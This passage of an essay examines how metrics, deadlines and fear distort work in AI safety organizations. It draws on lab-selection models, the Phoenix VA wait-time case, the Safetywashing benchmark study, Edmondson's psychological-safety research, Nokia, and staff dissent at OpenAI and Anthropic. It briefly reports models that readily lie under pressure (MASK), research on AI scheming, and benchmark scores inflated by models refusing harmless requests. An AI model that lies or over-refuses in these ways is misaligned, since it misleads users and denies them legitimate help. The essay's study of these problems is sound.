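Selection needs neither temptation nor confusion. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose members are all perfectly honest. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer studies but also fewer false alarms. A lab's power, W, is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and its chance of "finding" one that isn't there is

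W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

With a power of 0.8, a careful lab (e = 75) has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and a careless one (e = 15) has a rate of 20 percent. If one hypothesis in ten is true and only positive results are published, then by the model's formulas the careful lab runs about 625 studies in 1,000 rounds and publishes 78 findings, 28 of them false. The careless lab runs about 765 studies and publishes 199 findings, 138 of them false. It also publishes slightly more true findings, 61 against 50, but readers can't tell which they are.

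In Smaldino and McElreath's model, an old lab closes in every round, and a lab that has been successful at publishing founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Average effort falls, and false findings come to dominate. Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat one another's studies, and made the penalty for having a finding fail to replicate 100 times the reward for a new finding. Effort still declined, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications, because a few careless labs escape detection by luck and end up with the best records and the most students.

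Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite half a century of complaints about low power. They acknowledge that the figures don't show whether this is due to selection or to researchers deliberately cutting corners.

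The simulations ran for a million rounds, roughly 10,000 times the life of a typical lab, so they show the direction of change but not its speed. AI safety in its present form is too young to have gone through many generations, although methods spread quickly in a field that takes in new fellows every few months. Smaldino and McElreath think the decline occurs if negative results are hard to publish or if lower effort increases output. The first condition may not hold in AI safety, since anyone can post a failed experiment on a forum, but the second probably does. In a follow-up model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), both of the reforms named in the title can hold back the decline.

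### False waiting times in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. Its staff, like those of a safety organization, have the job of protecting people, and in 2014 some were found to have recorded false waiting times. The director of the Phoenix hospital system had made faster access to care her "Wildly Important Goal" and reported great progress. She claimed that 86 percent of primary care patients were seen within seven days of the date they wanted, and that half of new patients got an appointment within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) checked samples of patient records and estimated the true figures at about 59 and 16 percent.

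Small clerical choices produced much of the gap. Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 30 said they had entered the wrong desired date, which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven had "fixed" appointments with waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, which meant keeping the appointment but changing the date the patient was recorded as wanting. For new patients, the wait was counted only from when a clerk created the appointment, so a veteran could wait months before that without affecting the figures. The inspectors found over 3,500 people who were waiting for appointments but were not on the official list.

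Another measure counted the days until a doctor's third open appointment. Part of the doctors' performance pay depended on this number, and they could improve it by leaving slots empty. One manager noticed that a colleague with an excellent score was hardly using his eight o'clock appointments. In August 2013, when the average for new patients reached its best level, about 12 days, some 1,200 veterans were on the official list waiting for someone to schedule them.

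The worst allegation was that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not establish that late care had caused the deaths.

They also left open how far senior managers were to blame. The 2014 review found that executives knew their staff were using improper scheduling practices. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), based on a joint investigation with the FBI, reported no evidence that managers had organized a scheme or kept a secret list. Low-level schedulers had altered the data, partly because the measure was confusing, their training was poor and the practices had been widespread in the VA for years. Waiting times made up only about 8 to 10 percent of the director's own performance rating.

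These findings weaken the familiar account that managers falsified records to earn bonuses. The alternative is in some ways more worrying for a safety organization, because the numbers stopped matching patients' experience without anyone having to plan it. We can't tell from this case how much of the mismatch came from pressure and how much from confusion, though one clinic chief told investigators that a superior continually pressed her to meet the 14-day target when she was more concerned with patient care.

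The VA's inspectors could check the reported waits against medical records. An AI safety funder has no such record of harm prevented, so a gap between reported and actual impact could persist for much longer.

### The defense of goals

Ordóñez and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that organizations prescribe specific, demanding goals too freely, and that such goals narrow people's attention and encourage cheating. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists best known for research on goal setting, replied that the critics relied on striking anecdotes and neglected many studies in which specific, difficult goals raised performance. The VA case is the kind of anecdote they objected to. One can always find an organization where a target went badly wrong, so a single case reveals little about how often this happens.

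The two sides are partly talking about different outcomes, since a goal can increase both honest work and false claims. In a lab experiment, *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three ways of paying people to make words from scrambled letters: a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed sum per word, and a prize for doing better than others. People produced about the same number of correct words under all three, but those with a target claimed significantly more words they had not found. Everyone was paid for performance, so the experiment is not evidence against measuring results. It suggests that the danger comes from the threshold, where one more word can earn the whole bonus. A decision to renew or end a grant creates the same kind of threshold.

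Measures can also help when no money is attached to them. In *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang report a field experiment in a large retail chain, where store managers received information about a measure of profit, pay linked to that measure, both, or neither. The information and the pay each raised profits but did not reinforce each other, which fits the idea that both work mainly by directing attention. The critics fear this same effect, but profit is very close to a retail chain's aim, and AI safety has no measure that close to its own.

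Defenders of early proxies might reply that they can still be useful if someone checks them against later results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) did this for nine long-running trials in development economics, comparing predictions based on early measures with the long-term effects observed. The predictions tended to be too low. If evaluators know that their proxies underestimate effects, they can allow for the error, and they have reason to be patient with programs whose early numbers look weak. Fellowships could run similar checks by comparing their early measures with alumni's careers after five years.

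### Safety benchmarks and general ability

The most thorough test of a proxy measure in AI safety concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. A safety benchmark is supposed to measure a property such as honesty or fairness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmark scores measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

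They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

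| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
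| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to being tests of general ability. A company can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part correlates with capability at 0.77 and the benchmark's creators had included it only for contrast.

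One objection is that a test can track capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for its users, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues are concerned with where researchers should put their effort. If progress on a benchmark comes anyway as models grow, a safety researcher who spends a year on it adds little. This is a good argument about funding, but the benchmark can still describe the model accurately.

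The choice of models may also have inflated the correlations. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and scores on nearly any test improve over such a range. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looked at newer benchmarks for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, using 41 model versions from 12 developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on one safety measure and 0.26 on another. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them, so developers' choices evidently matter. But a single developer's models are usually fairly similar in capability, which would weaken the correlation even if safety scores still rose with capability over a wider range.

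Better benchmarks are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure separately from whether their beliefs are correct. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models that did well on truthfulness tests readily lied. Several members of the team had also criticized the older tests, and in this case showing that a measure was poor led researchers to a better question.

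Newer benchmarks also have weaknesses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight of them and concluded that they don't measure a single property called safety. A developer can raise a model's average score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. These scores influence testing before release, but according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), people rarely audit what the scores measure.

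The methods behind benchmarks are often weak too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, and only 16 percent of them used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Rewards for quick publication would explain this, but so would inexperience, and the papers covered AI in general rather than safety research specifically.

### Fast publication and its defenders

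Papers and posts are the other main measure of impact. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes how safety researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities. Much of their work appears first on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum, without peer review. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

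Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, defends publishing quickly. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. A finding about how a model behaves may be obsolete by the time reviewers approve it. Peer review in computer science is also poor, because the work is unpaid and tedious and some reviewers have a chatbot do it. On LessWrong, knowledgeable readers may respond in detail within days.

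Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a different reason for skipping papers, which is that people who expect human-level AI within two years don't want to spend time writing them. Their urgency comes from their own beliefs about AI, regardless of what their funders measure. Impact accountability could even counteract that urgency, since a funder who insisted on peer-reviewed papers would slow these researchers down and subject their work to outside review.

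The critics worry about who checks the research. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, says researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends on how many likes they get on Twitter. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, keep rediscovering known methods because they ignore the literature. Transformer also quotes a paper on AI "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, which warns that a small group of like-minded authors may read too much into odd behavior. The paper compares them to researchers who convinced themselves 50 years ago that apes had learned language.

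Likes are a particularly bad proxy measure, because an alarming result can earn them whether or not it is true. But neither the complaints nor the comparison with ape research shows that self-published work is less reliable than conference papers. To find out, someone would have to try to replicate a sample of findings from forums and a sample from conferences, then compare the success rates.

### What has changed researchers' choices

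Direct testimony about the choice of projects is rare. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people would take on, since the company might not let them publish months of work. A former OpenAI researcher added that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously about one company. They describe pressure to protect its image, which is different from pressure to show that safety work is succeeding, though the two could easily combine.

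The misuse of benchmarks is better documented, but it mostly concerns what companies report. A developer can present a capability gain as a safety gain even if no researcher chose the wrong problem. Ren and colleagues argue that research on supervising advanced AI drifted toward improving scores on mathematics and question answering, and they blame benchmarks that don't distinguish progress on supervision from progress on those tasks. That would be surrogation across a whole research area. Their evidence is their interpretation of the literature, and researchers who had good reasons for choosing those problems might describe the same history differently.

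The most common worry is that fellows and grantees avoid slow or uncertain questions because they need something to show. This is plausible but remains an inference. The multitask model predicts it when countable work competes with all other work for time in a 12-week fellowship, and MATS advertises its alumni's publications and citations. But nobody seems to have compared the research choices of people whose review is three months away with those of similar people whose review is three years away.

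Getting rid of impact measures would not leave researchers free to follow the evidence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, prestige drew a good share of the field's young researchers to the topic without any paper count. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than a random person from the internet.

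The fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not help with Altair's problem, because the model assumes the employer has already found a worker and covers only how she uses her time.

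## Psychological safety, silence and dissent

A researcher who suspects that her team is pursuing a metric rather than its actual goal can only help correct this by telling the others, and she will first consider how they might react. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can speak up, ask questions or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. If pressure to show impact destroys this belief, the team can reach a bad conclusion even when one member knows better.

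### What the term covers

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard, applied the idea of psychological safety to work teams. Members of a safe team expect to keep everyone's respect when they tell a mentor that his favorite experiment has a flaw, even though doing so is awkward. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) says that psychological safety does not mean being permissive or always cheerful. The theory of groupthink also implies that closeness within a team does not guarantee safety.

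Trust is harder to separate from psychological safety. Edmondson defines trust as expecting that another person's future actions will be good for one's interests. A fellow might trust her mentor and still keep quiet in the weekly meeting because she doesn't know how the rest of the group would respond. Edmondson accepts that her survey could not conclusively distinguish the two.

Legal protection is different from psychological safety. Whistleblower law may stop a company from firing an employee who reports a danger, but it can't make colleagues include that employee in later meetings. Team members can also argue freely among themselves without legal protection.

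### Better-led hospital units with more errors

Edmondson came to the subject in the early 1990s, when she joined researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She predicted that well-led units would have fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

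The pattern became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients don't explain it. A second researcher, who didn't know her results, then interviewed the nurses and watched them work. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes large differences between units. In the punitive units, managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

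Edmondson concluded that the number of errors on record depends on two things:

errors detected = errors made × share that come to light

Suppose staff in an open hospital unit make 10 errors a month and report 80 percent of them, while staff in a fearful unit make 20 and report only 10 percent. The records would show eight errors in the open unit and two in the fearful one, so a hospital that judged its managers by these records would promote the manager of the fearful unit, even though that unit makes twice as many errors.

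An AI company that counts staff reports of strange model behavior has the same problem. If the number doubles after a new manager arrives, the models may have become worse, or staff may have become more willing to report what they see. A target for reducing the number of reports would make the problem worse, much as the waiting-time target did in Phoenix.

The hospital study doesn't show that open units were safer, because no count of errors was wholly independent of how candid the staff were. With only eight units, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the real relationship may well be weaker than the one Edmondson found.

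### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson's 1999 study was larger and measured psychological safety directly. It examined whether psychologically safe teams did more "learning behavior", which includes seeking feedback, discussing errors, asking for help and experimenting. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." For each team, two or three managers who received its work filled in a separate survey.

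| Correlation of psychological safety with | Rated by the team | Rated by outside managers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The outside managers' ratings are the better guide, because people who like their team may rate everything about it highly. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation two measures have in common, is about 22 percent for observed performance. When Edmondson accounted for learning behavior, psychological safety was no longer significantly linked to performance. This fits her theory that safety improves results only by helping people find and correct mistakes.

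The survey captured one moment, so good performance could also have made teams feel safer, since a team that is doing well has less to fear from admitting an error. The survey also covered only one company, but this means that differences between employers can't explain the variation between teams, which made up about 39 percent of the variation in people's ratings of psychological safety. A claim that an AI company has an open culture may therefore hold for its interpretability team but not for the people who prepare its launches.

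One product development team in Edmondson's interviews was in a position similar to that of a research group with a demanding funder. It struggled to define its project because the assignment seemed to serve the company's internal needs rather than its customers. Several members didn't want to question the assignment for fear of annoying management. The team spent a long time perfecting ideas that it later abandoned, and a senior manager complained that it had consulted customers too late. Another development team, whose members trusted one another's decisions, talked to more than a hundred customers and changed its goal as a result.

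When members of a production team that stained furniture were unsure about a part, they would ask workers from outside the team whether they saw a problem with it, without saying what worried them. An AI safety evaluator who suspects a model of deception could similarly give a colleague the test log without mentioning her suspicion, though she would have to be willing to hear that the colleague found nothing.

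Later research broadly supports Edmondson, but with smaller effects than her most striking figures suggest. Frazier and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis combined 136 samples and confirmed most of the relationships they had predicted. *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, an evidence summary for managers, notes that many of these were only moderately strong and says it chose to highlight the strong ones, so managers who read only the highlights will expect too much. Even with a correlation of 0.4, other factors account for 84 percent of the variation in performance.

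### Whether high standards and safety stay separate

Edmondson argues in *The Fearless Organization* (2018) that psychological safety and standards are separate dimensions, so a team can have both, one or neither. She is responding to some managers' worry that a team that feels safe will stop trying.

| | Low standards | High standards |
|---|---|---|
| High psychological safety | Comfort | Learning and high performance |
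| Low psychological safety | Apathy | Anxiety |

Some evidence suggests that psychological safety alone is not enough. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli (2023) found that performance on routine tasks improved with psychological safety only up to a point and then declined. The decline was smaller where team members felt collectively accountable for their work. Edmondson had already pointed out in 1999 that learning behavior takes time and may not pay off on routine, repetitive work. In AI safety, running a fixed set of tests on a new model is fairly routine, but deciding what the tests should measure is not, so too much psychological safety is less of a worry there.

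Edmondson's two dimensions stay separate if high standards mean checking evidence thoroughly and reporting it honestly, because a team with such standards wants its members to admit errors. Accountability for impact often instead requires people to have succeeded by the next review, and then admitting an error counts against them.

Suppose a fellow finds a flaw in her main result shortly before a review. If the result stands, she has a 75 percent chance of an extension. If she reports the flaw, her chance is 40 percent. If she says nothing and the reviewers find it, which happens with probability q, her chance is 10 percent. Silence gives her the better chance whenever

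0.75(1 − q) + 0.10q > 0.40

which is true as long as q is below about 54 percent. Her teammates can be as kind as they like without changing this, because the penalty comes from the reviewers. If the reviewers gave her credit for finding the flaw, so that reporting it left her with a 70 percent chance, silence would pay only if q were below about 8 percent. Psychological safety and demanding reviews can coexist, but only if the reviewers reward the same honesty that the team does.

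In the furniture company Edmondson studied, psychological safety also had a correlation of 0.70 with what she calls context support, which is a team's access to the resources, information and rewards it needs. She suggests that this access makes people less insecure and defensive. A nonprofit that may run out of money in two months lacks such support. Yet the team that stained furniture was chronically short of people and still one of the most open, so scarcity makes silence more likely but not inevitable.

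Pressure can also keep people from reporting problems even when they aren't afraid to. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied nurses in nine hospitals chosen for the quality of their nursing. Each nurse ran into a failure roughly once an hour, usually something like a missing supply or piece of information. The nurse found a quick fix and moved on in 93 percent of cases, and told someone who might have dealt with the cause in only 7 percent. Reporting a missing supply is hardly embarrassing, but the nurses had no spare time and took pride in coping alone. An evaluator who repairs a broken test script three days before a launch may fail to mention it for the same reasons, and making her feel safer would not help much if she has no time to write the message.

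### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

Nokia was the largest seller of mobile phones when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, but within seven years it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, 2016) traces part of the decline to fear. It draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts.

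Nokia's top managers feared competitors and how shareholders would react to disappointing results. Middle managers worried more about people inside the company. Some executives had a reputation for shouting, and a manager who brought bad news risked losing status or a job. Many middle managers knew that Symbian, the aging operating system on Nokia's smartphones, could not soon match Apple's software. They played this down or stayed silent, and some promised delivery dates they doubted they could meet.

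The two fears reinforced each other. Top managers were afraid of falling behind, so they pushed for faster results, which made it more dangerous to admit that the software wasn't ready. Many top managers lacked the technical background to see this, so they believed the optimistic reports and pushed harder. Nokia kept developing new phones for the next season and neglected the operating system it would need a few years later.

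Something similar could happen in an AI company. Its leaders see a rival's new model and ask how soon they can release their own. The safety team, not wanting to look like an obstacle, describes an unfinished test as nearly done, and the leaders plan the launch around a result that doesn't exist yet.

Vuori and Huy interviewed people after Nokia had lost, which weakens their evidence. By then, middle managers had reason to remember frightening bosses, since fear is a better excuse for silence than indifference, and top managers had reason to say that nobody had warned them. Everyone also knew which warnings had been right. People at Nokia probably voiced many other doubts that proved unfounded, and nobody would think to mention those in an interview.

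The study also doesn't compare Nokia with a similar company whose managers were less afraid. BlackBerry lost most of its market to Apple and Google too, and Nokia might have done so even if its managers had been completely candid. The interviews are good evidence of how fear can keep bad news from the people who need it, but much weaker evidence that fear caused Nokia's downfall.

The leading AI companies also differ from Nokia in that many of their leaders can follow a technical argument and their researchers criticize them in public, which should make silence less likely. No comparable set of interviews exists for an AI company, so the evidence on dissent there consists mainly of resignations, open letters and dismissals.

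### The price of speaking at OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

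The agreements make it hard to draw conclusions from the earlier silence of OpenAI's former staff. Someone who had felt free to disagree with colleagues might still have kept quiet after leaving, to protect their savings. A company could have open discussions internally and still prevent the public from hearing about them, so exit terms and psychological safety need separate attention.

In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that one was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, a leader of the failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about safety measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments.

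Such cases are typically disputed. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a later one, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, over alleged sexual discrimination. Beiermeister, who had recently opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, denies the allegation. An outsider can't tell from the timing whether her opposition had anything to do with the firing. Her colleagues may not have known either, but if they suspected a connection, they could have become more cautious even if there was none.

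### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma also wrote about crises well beyond AI, and had plans that included studying poetry. The letter's mention of pressure seems relevant to whether pressure impairs judgment, but Tech Brew's account doesn't mention any particular decision at Anthropic that pressure had made worse.

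Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, predicted more specifically that selling advertisements in ChatGPT would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules about them. Anyone can check in a few years whether OpenAI has kept those rules. Sharma's statement is harder to test, though it may be just as sincere.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026 attracted far more attention than Sharma's. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written five days later, reports 169 million views for Coxon's announcement and about 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of gambling with people's lives. However, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on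 it.

Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

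According to paddo, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade. People hide what they think because they believe others would disapprove, but when a few speak up, the rest learn that others agree and speak up too. Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press fits this explanation. But Anthropic's leaders had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and Nolan notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Much of what Hubinger and Marks wrote was therefore not a secret. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was more striking, because it concerned his employer's work and his own job.

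The colleagues' support is some evidence that people at Anthropic can speak freely, but employees take little risk in stating a view that their chief executive shares. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Psychological safety matters most when someone opposes a decision that the leaders want to make, and Coxon and Amodei were further apart on what companies should do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei had just published an essay arguing that companies could pace the work without halting it. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's description of the danger, which doesn't mean that they supported a ban.

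Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes the warning more credible, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Equity also makes the silence of those who stayed harder to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an employee with unvested equity had a financial reason to keep quiet, even without fearing colleagues or agreeing with the company.

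### Staff who can't easily be replaced

In the following weeks, it became clear how much influence some researchers have. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), describes OpenAI staff who openly criticized a political group that supports the AI industry. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

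OpenAI disputes part of this account. A spokesperson told Axios that the company has a lot of internal debate and thinks that is good, but bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash and several safety incidents. They might have changed course without the campaigns, so the timing doesn't prove that dissent worked.

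The campaigns may be better evidence of researchers' bargaining power than of psychological safety. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Researchers whom every rival wants to hire can criticize the boss even if they don't expect the boss to take it well. Their example may not encourage a colleague who needs the job to keep a visa.

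On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies and "the trust essential to our work". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and that the confidential information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organization.

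Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent. OpenAI describes them as a matter of security, and both interpretations could be right. A company that builds dangerous technology has to control who sees its secrets, and a safety researcher who believes the technology is dangerous should want it to. But if the three had found a hazard and reported it internally without result, sharing it with an outside safety group would look more like a last resort than a breach of trust. Judging the case requires knowing what they shared, whether it could help an attacker, and whether they had tried to raise the issue internally.

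The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Employees who think the three gave away material that could help thieves can keep criticizing OpenAI's policies, but those who think the company punished people for worrying about safety may stop putting doubts in writing. OpenAI could influence this by explaining to staff in some detail how it distinguishes criticism from a leak.

### Reading dissent and silence

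Edmondson's hospital equation also applies to dissent. The number of complaints outsiders hear depends on how many concerns staff have and how willing they are to voice them. Many public critics may therefore mean that a company has serious problems or that it is safe to criticize, and silence may mean that staff are content or afraid.

Some kinds of dissent are more informative than others. Suppose that in any given year, serving staff publicly criticize an open company with a probability of 40 percent and a closed one, where internal channels have failed, with a probability of 20 percent. Suppose an angry resignation occurs with a probability of 10 percent at an open company and 30 percent at a closed one. One can then update the odds that a company is open with

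new odds = old odds × P(event if open) / P(event if closed)

In a made-up but plausible example, criticism from serving staff doubles the odds that the company is open, and an angry resignation cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If both happen and one treats them as independent, even odds become two to three, or a 40 percent chance that the company is open. On these numbers, an episode like Coxon's should hardly change anyone's mind, although Anthropic's critics could cite the resignation and its defenders could cite the staff criticism.

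Loyalty to the mission makes interpretation even harder. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argued that people who care about an organization try to change it before they leave. This would explain why so many employees of AI companies sign letters and stay. People who joined to prevent a catastrophe have an unusually strong reason to speak up when they think their employer is making one more likely.

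The same conviction can make criticism feel like betrayal. To someone who believes that a careful company must stay ahead, a public complaint that drives away recruits or customers embarrasses colleagues and also increases the danger by helping a more reckless rival. A critic may accept this reasoning too and keep quiet without being threatened. A survey of psychological safety wouldn't record this silence as fear, because the critic might truthfully answer that colleagues would listen.

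Most of what is known about dissent in AI safety comes from two companies whose researchers could find another job within days. Critics face worse conditions in nonprofits and fellowships because there are few grantmakers and much of the hiring depends on personal recommendations. A fellow who offends one senior person may worry about her prospects across the field. If she doesn't mention that her mentor's research agenda has stopped working, no journalist will report her silence, and her mentor will probably give her an excellent reference.

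## What deadlines do to risk reports

A researcher who does speak up still has to get her finding to the person who decides. It usually passes through a team lead, a summary and a meeting, and it can weaken at each stage without anyone meaning to hide it. Suppose four people summarize a test result in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping its main caveat. The chance that the caveat reaches the decision-maker is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If a deadline makes people write shorter summaries, that chance falls.

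A deadline can also shift the burden of proof. An engineer who sees a 20 percent chance of failure can't prove that a launch is safe or that it is dangerous. The launch waits if the rule requires someone to show that it is safe, but goes ahead on the same evidence if the rule requires someone to show that it is dangerous.

NASA, the US space agency, lost two shuttles, and each time its engineers or contractors had worried beforehand about the part that failed. The official investigations published charts, emails and testimony that show how the warnings weakened. This record is far more detailed than anything available about an AI company.

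### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in sections in Utah, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, used testimony to reconstruct the events of the evening before the launch.

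Forecasters expected an unusually cold night in Florida, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly. At 8:45 p.m. they began a teleconference with managers at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project for NASA. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson went through the evidence. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

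Marshall's managers challenged this. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings on that coldest launch, but also on one at 75°F, so temperature didn't obviously explain the problem. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

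Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson explained their concerns again, and gave up when they saw that they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers.

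In the recommendation it faxed to NASA, Thiokol still acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight and that more gas might get past the first ring before it sealed. But it called the temperature data inconclusive, said the backup ring would hold, and advised NASA to proceed. When Marshall officials asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it.

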